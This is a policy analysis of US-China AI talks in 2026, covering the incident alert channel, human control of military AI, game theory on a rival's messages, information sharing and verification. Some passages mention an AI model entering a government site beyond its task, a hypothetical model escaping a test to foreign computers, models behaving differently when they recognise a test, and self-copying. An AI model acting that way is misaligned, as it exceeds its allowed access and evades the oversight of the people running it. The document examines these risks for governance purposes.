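American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on the talks six months earlier. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one, which included officials from several other ministries. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and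 held no second round before Biden left office.

Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to open a dialogue on AI. Their meetings in Beijing and Washington also produced new bodies for trade and investment, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of this discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

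According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier. Moving the talks from diplomats to economic officials put AI in the busiest channel between the two governments, with leads who can speak for their presidents. It also put AI in the same talks as tariffs, so a trade dispute could delay discussions of AI.

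### The September agreement

On 25 September, the White House published the results of the Washington summit. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, they included a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry announced the same two measures the next day as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The ministry continued to call the technology artificial intelligence but said it respected the American wording.

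The difference in names could cause confusion about which accidents to report. If American officials take "SI" to mean only the most advanced systems, they might not report an accident with an older model, while Chinese officials who read "AI" might expect them to. A written definition would remove the confusion, but neither government has published one.

The two governments also differ over where the dialogue should lead. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, Yeni Şafak reported. Trump had agreed to the alert system but said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. For China, the talks could be a step towards wider rules, while the American side seems to want a way to handle accidents as the AI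 race continues.

Bessent described the American plans more fully on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents and wanted to prevent misunderstandings between their systems. An exchange of testing practices would overlap with the safety institutes' work, so other members of the network have an interest in what the Americans offer.

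### Whether the dialogue has met

By early December 2026, there was no public report that the new dialogue had held a formal meeting. Bessent and He had discussed AI in New York in September, before their presidents announced the dialogue. The next round was due in November.

The US-China AI talks might have taken place on either of two occasions. Bessent planned to meet He in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. The L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) listed the intended subjects as safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies, and added that earlier talks had produced few tangible results. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and that officials were settling the agenda and participants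 in person and online. No other outlet seems to have reported that date, and no account of a meeting on that day has followed.

Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Officials may have held a first working meeting privately without announcing it, though a government that wanted to reassure the public would have good reason to announce one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which gives their officials another deadline.

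### What is known about the alert channel

Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements leave out who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident and what either side must do after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private. If not, they have so far agreed only to have a channel.

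An accident that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 shows why the threshold will be hard to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records, and an American official could reasonably call the incident minor. But if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Chinese security officials might have suspected American intelligence, and a warning would have been most valuable in the hours before they reached that conclusion. A threshold based only on damage would miss such a case unless it were extended to any entry into a foreign government's computers, which would produce many more alerts and might force companies to report embarrassing failures to a rival.

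Bessent's formula also refers to a government's own models, but ownership is not always clear. A criminal in a third country can download an open-weight Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. China might not know about the attack, or might not consider itself responsible for a model someone else is running.

A channel also needs working equipment and people who are ready to answer. During the Cold War, operators in Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour so they would know at once if it failed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

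In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical accident could look like an attack. The two governments could reduce that danger by committing to acknowledge an alert within an hour, name a technical contact and send a second message once the facts are clearer. Neither side would have to accept blame or reveal how a model works.

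### Human control of military decisions

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He described the understanding as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

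Bessent's words allow two readings, because in the same interview he spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major" operations. If a commander approves an air campaign and software then chooses 200 targets, a human has been involved in launching the operation but perhaps not in choosing any of the targets. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would carry out the understanding or how anyone would check compliance.

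Biden and Xi made a narrower but firmer commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment in its account of their meeting. The 2026 understanding covers much more but rests on one official's description of a conversation. It may still be a useful starting point, since American negotiators can now ask their Chinese counterparts to confirm it in writing. Until the Chinese negotiators do so, members of an AI safety regime should not treat it as a commitment.

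### Divided responsibility

The dialogue needs several agencies on each side to act together, and no single agency controls all the necessary people and information.

In Washington, Bessent leads on relations with China, but the experts who test models work for the Commerce Department. The two departments openly disagreed in November, when Bessent wanted tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a less restrictive approach, the L.A. Times reported. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new chip rule that Commerce issued. Bessent would probably now need help from Commerce, which he has just overruled, to discuss testing with China.

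The Pentagon has its own talks with China. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington for two days in early November to discuss crisis communications. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differing views within the US administration have slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). It is unclear whether a warning about a dangerous encounter caused by an AI system on a warship should go through the defence officials or the new incident channel.

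China divides the work at least as much. He Lifeng leads the talks, and the commerce ministry reports on them. The foreign ministry announced the dialogue. But when a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The Cyberspace Administration regulates public AI services, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees much of the industry, and the armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. An American official with a question about testing may therefore need an answer from people who are not at the talks.

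A hypothetical incident shows how passing a warning through several agencies could delay it. At 5 p.m. on a Friday in Washington (6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing), an American company discovers that its model has escaped from a test and reached computers in Shanghai. The company tells the testing centre at Commerce, which tells the Treasury. The Treasury contacts He's office, which looks for the regulator that can reach the computers' owner. If each of these four steps takes three hours, the warning reaches the regulator 12 hours later, at 6 p.m. on Saturday in Beijing. By then the owner may have found the intruder and reported an American attack. A duty officer on each side with authority to send a first warning could cut the delay to minutes, but several agencies would have to give up the right to approve the message first.

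Divided responsibility cannot explain all of the delay. Trump and Xi also agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). So the two governments can follow up a summit when they want to. Farm trade is easier because both have officials who have handled it for decades and can measure success in tonnes of soybeans. Neither has comparable staff for AI, which is also the technology on which they compete hardest. From outside, these obstacles are hard to distinguish from a lack of political will. If both governments named an office and a duty officer and the channel still went unused, that would suggest a lack of will.

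Staffing also limits what a regime can ask for, because few officials in any government understand both model testing and China. The same experts may have to prepare the US-China dialogue, the network's meetings and the next summit. Members could give them a short list of technical questions to work on between meetings, so that progress doesn't depend on a vice premier's availability.

### Using a bilateral channel for a wider regime

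The US-China dialogue gives neither government a say in the other's rules. The United States issued its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and American officials maintain that such controls are not negotiable. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but China cannot stop the restrictions. The United States likewise has no vote on how China registers its chatbots. Both sides can therefore talk without settling who has authority over whom, which makes the dialogue acceptable to governments that would reject a common regulator.

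A regime that includes the United States could consult China through the dialogue. Before adopting a new test, its members could ask the American delegation to take the draft to Beijing and bring back comments by a fixed date. China could likewise take a draft standard from the World AI Cooperation Organization to Washington for comment.

But the other members would not be in the room, so Britain, Japan and Kenya would depend on an American account of what China said. The Americans might leave out a Chinese objection that supported another member's argument. Bessent and He also handle tariffs, so an American negotiator could soften a point about testing to gain something on trade. Members can limit these risks by agreeing on written questions beforehand, requesting written replies from China, and stating that the delegation may collect comments but not accept changes.

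Some members are building their own channels with China. In November 2026 Australia, which belongs to the network of safety institutes, agreed with China to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, according to *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* from UDN. A second channel lets members compare what China tells Australia with what it tells the United States, and it may survive if the American channel breaks down. It also lets China hear different answers from different members and press the one most willing to compromise, as Russia could once the NATO allies began speaking separately. To benefit from several channels, members would need to share notes after each meeting and agree in advance which questions any of them may answer alone.

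## What members and a rival can tell each other

An outsider without a vote can still influence members through what it tells them, so it has a reason to exaggerate some dangers and play down others. Members therefore need to know whether they can learn anything from its messages. Economists call this the problem of "cheap talk", meaning messages that require no sacrifice to send, commit nobody to anything, and can't be checked by the listener.

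### Why a biased outsider can still be informative

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. One party knows a fact and sends a message about it, and another then makes a decision that affects both. In an AI safety regime, the informed party could be Country R, the rival in the invented cyber test, and the fact could be the severity of a hazard that R's engineers have found.

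The hazard's severity, t, runs from 0 to 1, and members consider every value equally likely before they hear from R. They want their response to match the severity, so their ideal response is t. R's ideal is t + b, where b is its bias. R might want a stronger response than members do because strict rules would slow members' companies.

Suppose b is 0.05 and the true severity is 0.5. R would like a response of 0.55, so if members believed any number it gave, it would report 0.55. Members who expected this would subtract 0.05, R would add more to compensate, and soon no exact figure would be believable.

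Vague messages can still convey useful information. Suppose R says only that the hazard is "low", "medium" or "high", and members respond to each word with the midpoint of the range it covers. With b at 0.05, "medium" covers severities from about 0.13 to 0.47 and produces a response of 0.30, while "high" produces 0.73. If the severity is 0.4, R would like a response of 0.45. The truthful word, "medium", produces a response that is 0.15 too low for R, but "high" would produce one that is 0.28 too high, so R has no reason to exaggerate.

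The bias limits how many words R can use. At the boundary between two ranges, R must be equally content with either word. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, shows that each range must then differ in length from its neighbour by 4b. When R wants a stronger response, the ranges grow longer towards the top of the scale. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Because L must be positive, R can use N words only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.05, this is 0.6 for three words and 1.2 for four, so R can use at most three.

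| Bias (b) | Distinguishable messages | Boundaries | Members' responses | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.50 | 0% |

The last column compares members' average squared error with the error they would make if they heard nothing and always responded at 0.5. When the conflict of interest is modest, R has only two or three words, but those words remove most of the error.

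R's least informative word is "high", which covers more than half the scale when b is 0.05. If R wanted a weaker response than members did, perhaps to protect its own exports, "low" would be the least informative word instead. Members should therefore work out whether an outsider wants a stronger or weaker response than they do before deciding which of its statements to rely on.

The table shows the best result the two sides can reach. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) points out that a useless exchange is also always possible. If members ignore everything R says, R has no reason to choose its words carefully, and members are then right to ignore it. Talk also conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same decision whatever the facts. For example, a rival that always wants members to lift their chip controls cannot inform them by words alone whether the controls are dangerous.

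Nobody can measure b for a real government, but experts have opinions about where American and Chinese interests overlap. Before the September 2026 summit, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel asked 13 people to rate the feasibility and value of twelve possible topics for talks, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or in unofficial dialogues. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that the topics with the best combined ratings were AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state groups, and nuclear risk.

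The former officials were much less hopeful than the others. They gave better than even chances to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The survey is small, and Kimmel found the respondents mostly through professional contacts, so it gives only a rough idea of where the bias might be low.

In the model, the two sides need to want similar enough things, but they don't need to trust each other. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) likewise credits mutual interest rather than trust for the survival of the think tank's long-running unofficial talks on AI with Chinese experts.

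### Evidence, reputation and shared meanings

Crawford and Sobel's model leaves out several things that could make a real outsider more informative, including evidence that members can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Members can then also learn from what the speaker withholds. If they know that R ran five tests but showed them only two results, they can suspect that the other three look worse. R's claim about leaked solutions in the invented cyber test was verifiable, so members could use it despite R's commercial motive.

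Reputation can also help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews a version of the model in which some speakers always tell the truth and the others want to be thought honest. If that wish is strong enough, the speaker reveals everything. An outsider that expects to comment on tests for many years has more reason to protect its reputation than one that expects the talks to collapse within months.

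Blume and colleagues also describe a result that counts against limiting an outsider to one round of comments. With several rounds of two-way communication, both sides can almost always do better than with a single message. But the result depends on a carefully constructed lottery that decides whether the speaker reveals more later, which is very different from how diplomats negotiate. The delays that repeated rounds would cause probably matter more to members than this result.

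The basic model covers one hazard at a time. If R would exaggerate two hazards by the same amount, it may still be able to tell members truthfully which is worse, because the exaggerations cancel out. Members could therefore ask an outsider to rank a list of hazards instead of scoring each one.

Finally, R's three words work only if both sides understand them the same way. Kimmel notes that Chinese and American officials may use terms such as "secure" and "controllable" with different aims, one side thinking of users and the other of protecting domestic technology from foreign threats.

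### Criteria for deciding what to share

A true message that is useful to members' safety can still help a competitor. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two ways unofficial talks could do harm. The first is "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use abilities (those suited to both civilian and military, or both good and harmful, purposes). The second is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant reveals how capable a country's systems are when its government would rather keep that private. An expert could do this by mentioning which research a company is funding, without explaining any technique. A rival could then invest to counter a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain.

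Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, addresses similar concerns by asking whether the information includes a company's proprietary secrets and whether a leak could advance research on AI capabilities or endanger national security. Thurnherr would share by default if both answers are no, withhold if either is yes, and otherwise decide case by case. The paper is about what the British and American institutes should tell the network of safety institutes, so Thurnherr assumes a friendly audience.

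Rivals are the subject of Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether joint work would:

- advance the most capable AI everywhere
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a power grid
- give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a way into shared software.

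They conclude that verification research and writing shared protocols are easier areas than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise rivals to avoid the harder two.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, because safety research can strengthen a competitor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make a model follow democratic values or Communist Party ideology. Tests of hacking ability can be used to train models to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs.

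### From incident definitions to model details

**Incident definitions**, which cover what counts as an AI incident, how much damage makes it worth reporting, and what it means for a system to have "caused" it, are the easiest information to share. Thurnherr lists them as information to share by default, as do Adan and colleagues in a table published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Common definitions would be useful for the US-China incident channel, for example, and wouldn't reveal how to build a model. The United States might even learn more than China from the exchange. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

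**Test standards** specify which models to test and for what dangers. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols suitable for rivals because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. The danger is more political than technical, since governments and companies use standard-setting to promote their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese companies promoting favourable standards at the International Telecommunication Union, but regard such misuse as the exception. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also favours standards, principles and guidelines over arms control as a subject for talks.

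Adan and colleagues list **testing software** among the low-risk items. Bucknall and colleagues place infrastructure among the harder areas, but that category also includes shared computing clusters, which a partner could sabotage or use to develop something dangerous. They doubt that general testing platforms, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, would expose sensitive information. The tasks that run on these platforms are more sensitive, so members could share the software without the questions on weapons or hacking.

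**Test results** are harder to classify. Thurnherr sorts them mainly by timing and considers pre-release results too sensitive to share until the company has released the model. Even then, the right level of detail is uncertain. Bucknall and colleagues sort evaluations by subject, and see less danger in sharing tests for false or biased content than tests for cyberattack capabilities. Sorting by subject protects secrets, but a regime has most reason to consult a rival about the results that are hardest to share.

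Adan and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to volunteer their models for an institute to test if they know the results will be shared more widely. Members could then lose the information they had hoped to exchange.

**Safeguards** cause the sharpest disagreement. RAND would be wary of discussing most technical methods, but Guest and Williams would share those that do little to make a model more capable. Their examples include detecting when a system behaves abnormally and preventing it from seeking excessive influence. To decide what to share, members could ask whether a safeguard would make a model more attractive to an ordinary customer. Training on human ratings makes a model more attractive, but an alarm that sounds when a model tries to copy itself probably doesn't. RAND's concern applies even to the alarm, because a government that trusts its AI more may use it in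 more dangerous settings, including its armed forces.

**Model details** include weights, training data and unpublished algorithms. None of these analysts would share them with a rival, and Thurnherr would not share them even with the network of allied institutes. Members can still discuss with a rival how to protect them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on standards for securing model weights, provided that each developer keeps its own defences secret. This would help members if it stopped criminals from stealing a rival's most dangerous model.

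Together these judgements suggest the following order for a rival:

| Information | Help to safety | Help to a competitor | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident definitions | High, because warnings become clearer | Very low | Share openly |
| Test standards | High | Low | Share drafts and invite comments |
| Testing software | Moderate | Low without sensitive tasks | Share the platform only |
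| Test results | High for severe dangers | Moderate to high, but falls with time | Share summaries after release |
| Safeguards | High | Low for some alarms, high for some training methods | Decide case by case |
| Model details | Low once good test results are available | Very high | Withhold |

The experts' agreement on the low-risk items is weaker evidence than it looks. Adan and colleagues adapted their table from Thurnherr's work, Thurnherr co-wrote the Bucknall study, and Oliver Guest helped write both the table and *Topics for track IIs*. These sources all rely on judgement, since nobody has measured how much a particular disclosure speeds up a competitor.

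Bucknall and colleagues differ most from RAND over whether technical subjects are too dangerous to discuss with a rival. They rank verification research among the most suitable areas, although it is highly technical, because it mostly confirms what a state has already claimed about its systems. RAND's rule is easier for a cautious official to apply, but it would also exclude technical questions on which a rival's engineers could help.

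### Staged release, closed sessions and methods without results

Members can share information in stages and tell some parties more than others. The safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit already vary disclosure by audience. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes the rule. Companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to give fuller details to trusted actors, including their home governments. A regime could add a level for a rival, which would receive more detail than the public but less than the trusted actors.

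The regime could then share more with a rival in stages. China Daily reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing" of limited information about worrying incidents, including some that are already public. For example, members might agree on incident definitions with Country R in January, exchange sample test tasks in April, and share summary results in October if R had done its part. If R sent nothing in April, members would have lost very little.

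Delay also makes information less valuable to a competitor. A technique that gives a company an advantage in March may be common knowledge by December. But a warning about a model's dangers is less useful to members once people have been using the model for six months, so members would need to exempt urgent hazards from the delay.

Separate sessions let members discuss sensitive matters without excluding a rival from the whole meeting. Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. A three-day meeting could therefore cover definitions and standards with the rival present on the first day, admit all members but not the rival on the second, and admit only that smaller group on the third. The rival would notice its exclusion from the last two days, and some members would also be excluded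 from the third. Adan and colleagues also recommend secure procedures for passing on technical details, similar to those that national units investigating money laundering use to exchange information.

Closed sessions can't prevent a participant from saying too much in an open one. Guest and Williams point out that some people may deliberately reveal a secret in the hope of building trust. Members can reduce the risk by agreeing on topics beforehand and choosing carefully whom to send. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, want more technical experts in unofficial talks, with American national laboratories taking a leading role. They work for one of these laboratories, Sandia, but their argument is reasonable because diplomats may not recognise a flawed test. Testing experts are safer to send than the people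 who train a company's newest model because they know fewer secrets.

The two sides can also compare methods without sharing their models' scores. Suppose members and R each give their own model a 200-question test, then repeat it with the questions reworded. Members report that their score changed by three percentage points, and R reports a change of 15. Both learn that the wording needs work without learning whether the other's model scored 40% or 90%.

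Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, test systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test, and build sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that a model cannot escape. What Crawford and Sobel call bias, the difference between the two sides' interests, should be small here because no government benefits from a model that escapes its operators.

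But even methods can be sensitive. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers use techniques that bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and later became part of the standard instructions for some models. An institute that shared a similar discovery today might help a rival improve its models as well as its tests.

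### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, devices that prevent people from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs for them with its rival, the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

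The United States did not extend the same help to China or Pakistan, although RAND believes that circumstances tended to favour sharing with them too. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts, and argues that American AI safety specialists should get to know their Chinese counterparts before the two sides urgently need to cooperate. American officials also feared that if Pakistan's leaders had firmer control over their weapons, they would keep them more ready for use, increasing the overall danger.

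The Soviet case is a good precedent for sharing a safety device that does not make the weapon itself more powerful. Many AI safeguards are harder to separate from the system they protect, because the training that makes a model obey its operators also makes it more useful to them. The closest equivalents to the nuclear locks are probably alarms, shutdown procedures and rules for guarding weights. The case is weaker evidence for consultation, since the United States was giving its rival a design rather than asking for comments on a rule it planned to adopt.

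### Leaks and intelligence

Critics of talks with China fear that American experts will give away more than they learn. Choosing safe topics answers only part of this objection, because attending a meeting may make participants easier targets for spies whatever the agenda. Guest and Williams deliberately leave out this danger. Kimmel reports a further complaint that Beijing has little incentive to concede anything and may draw out talks to delay changes it dislikes.

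One reply is that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND partly agrees, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up. When RAND wrote this in January 2025, it considered the United States clearly ahead in technical safety. By October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmarks, down from 15% earlier in the year, China Daily reports. A smaller gap means that Chinese experts have less to gain from a leak and American experts have more to learn, though any remaining advantage may seem more worth protecting.

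Former American officials have also argued that the talks inform the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying in July 2026 that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chu added that without talks the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

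Whether the United States gains more than it loses from talks depends on who attends, what they know, and how much each side could find out by other means. American engineers can download many Chinese models and test them without asking anyone in Beijing. Talks are more valuable for learning what those tests can't reveal, such as how Chinese regulators respond to an accident or which dangers worry them most.

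Chu's argument also gives Chinese officials a reason to be guarded. If they believe American delegates have come to look for weaknesses, they will admit fewer problems with their own models, and those are the problems that people running a safety regime most need to hear about. American experts would have the same reason for caution if the World AI Cooperation Organization invited them to comment on a draft. Both sides could agree on written questions before each technical meeting and answer no others. They would collect less intelligence that way, but their engineers might speak more freely about the hazards those questions cover.

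## Verifying the conduct of a state outside the regime

Members learn from written answers what a rival says it is doing. If the rival has also made a commitment, such as to test every model it trains with more than 10^26 operations, members will want to check that it complies. A state without a vote has good reasons to dislike being checked. Members design the checks, so the rival would have to admit inspectors or install equipment under rules it could only comment on. It may suspect that the inspectors are spies, or that members chose the compute threshold to catch its companies and spare their own. It can also refuse, because a state is bound only by verification it has agreed to.

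In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. A "prover" tries to show that it is following the rules, and a "verifier" tries to find out whether it is. In an arms treaty between two equal powers, each takes both roles. A non-member state that is consulted would be only a prover unless members let it check them too.

### Who inspects whom

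Members can monitor a non-member from a distance, which demands the least of it. Satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, customs records list shipments of chips, and intelligence agencies collect other information. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on such methods to verify their 1972 arms agreements, in which each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Only the members' agencies see the data, and each government judges for itself whether the non-member has broken a promise. The non-member gets nothing automatically in return, but no foreign inspector enters its territory.

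Members would learn little about AI this way. Baker and colleagues point out that finding out what a data centre is used for is much harder than locating it. Secret evidence is also hard to use in public. In 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that turned out to be wrong, while IAEA inspectors in Iraq had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. A rival accused using secret intelligence can deny everything, and most members could not tell who was right.

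Alternatively, the two sides can inspect each other. Experts from both sides see the data, and each side judges the other, usually after raising its doubts in a joint commission. The rival is treated as an equal and sees as much of the members' AI as they see of its own. But in a regime of ten states, one member may have most of the data centres that interest the rival. If that member is the United States, it would bear most of the intrusion, and Kenya or Singapore would have to rely on American reports about China. Inspections would also give each side's intelligence officers a reason to visit the other.

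A third body could inspect both sides, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Its inspectors see the detailed records and keep them confidential, and its governing board decides whether a state has complied. The rival gets a finding that other countries may believe, and possibly gains access to trade. Belfield would allow countries to import the most advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

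A third-party inspectorate takes years to build and has limited power to punish violations. The IAEA mainly refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States both have a veto. An AI inspectorate that did the same could expose a breach by either country but would have to rely on other states to respond.

| | Members watch from outside | Each side inspects the other | A third body inspects both |
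|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the data | Members' own agencies | Experts from both sides | The body's inspectors, who report conclusions |
| Who judges a breach | Each member | Each side | The body's governing board |
| What the outsider gets | No inspectors on its territory | Equal access to members' sites | A credible finding, and perhaps trade |

These arrangements can be combined. Scher and colleagues propose that a technical body coordinate verification, and they also support separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, although China is a member in their plan, with a seat on the executive council.

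### India's listed reactors

India shows what a state outside a treaty may accept if the reward is large enough. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. The plutonium for the 1974 test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded to that test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that placed all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, except for the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty. India refused because it used some of its facilities for weapons. By 2008 it was so short of uranium that its power reactors ran at about half their capacity.

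In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. In return, the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India. India's plan covered 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building. Earlier supply deals already required safeguards on six of those 14.

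The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement in August 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule the following month. The agreement entered into force in May 2009. India added reactors to the agreement's list in stages and finished listing all 14 in 2014. At a listed reactor, inspectors check the operator's records against the fuel they count, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved fuel between visits. They have no right to enter the eight reactors India left off the list.

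India bought uranium from Russia, France, Kazakhstan and later Canada, and its reactors produced far more electricity. It did not get a vote in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus. India applied to join in 2016, but China has opposed its admission.

Critics of the deal argued that imported uranium for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. A similar arrangement for AI would have the same weakness. If a rival listed its commercial data centres and received foreign chips for them, it could move its domestic chips to unlisted military sites. The division between civilian and military sites would also be harder to maintain, because engineers can copy a model from a listed data centre to an unlisted one in a few hours.

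India was also only partly an outsider. It helped found the IAEA and regularly sits on its board, so it had a vote in the body that would judge its compliance, though not in the group whose export rules it wanted to satisfy. An AI safety regime could make the same distinction by giving the rival a vote on the inspectorate's board but not on the rules. The board vote would give the rival some protection against biased findings, but it would also be a real decision right, because members would have to accept the rival's vote on whether they themselves had broken the rules.

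### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a different obstacle, that two rivals may not trust each other's methods of measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately.

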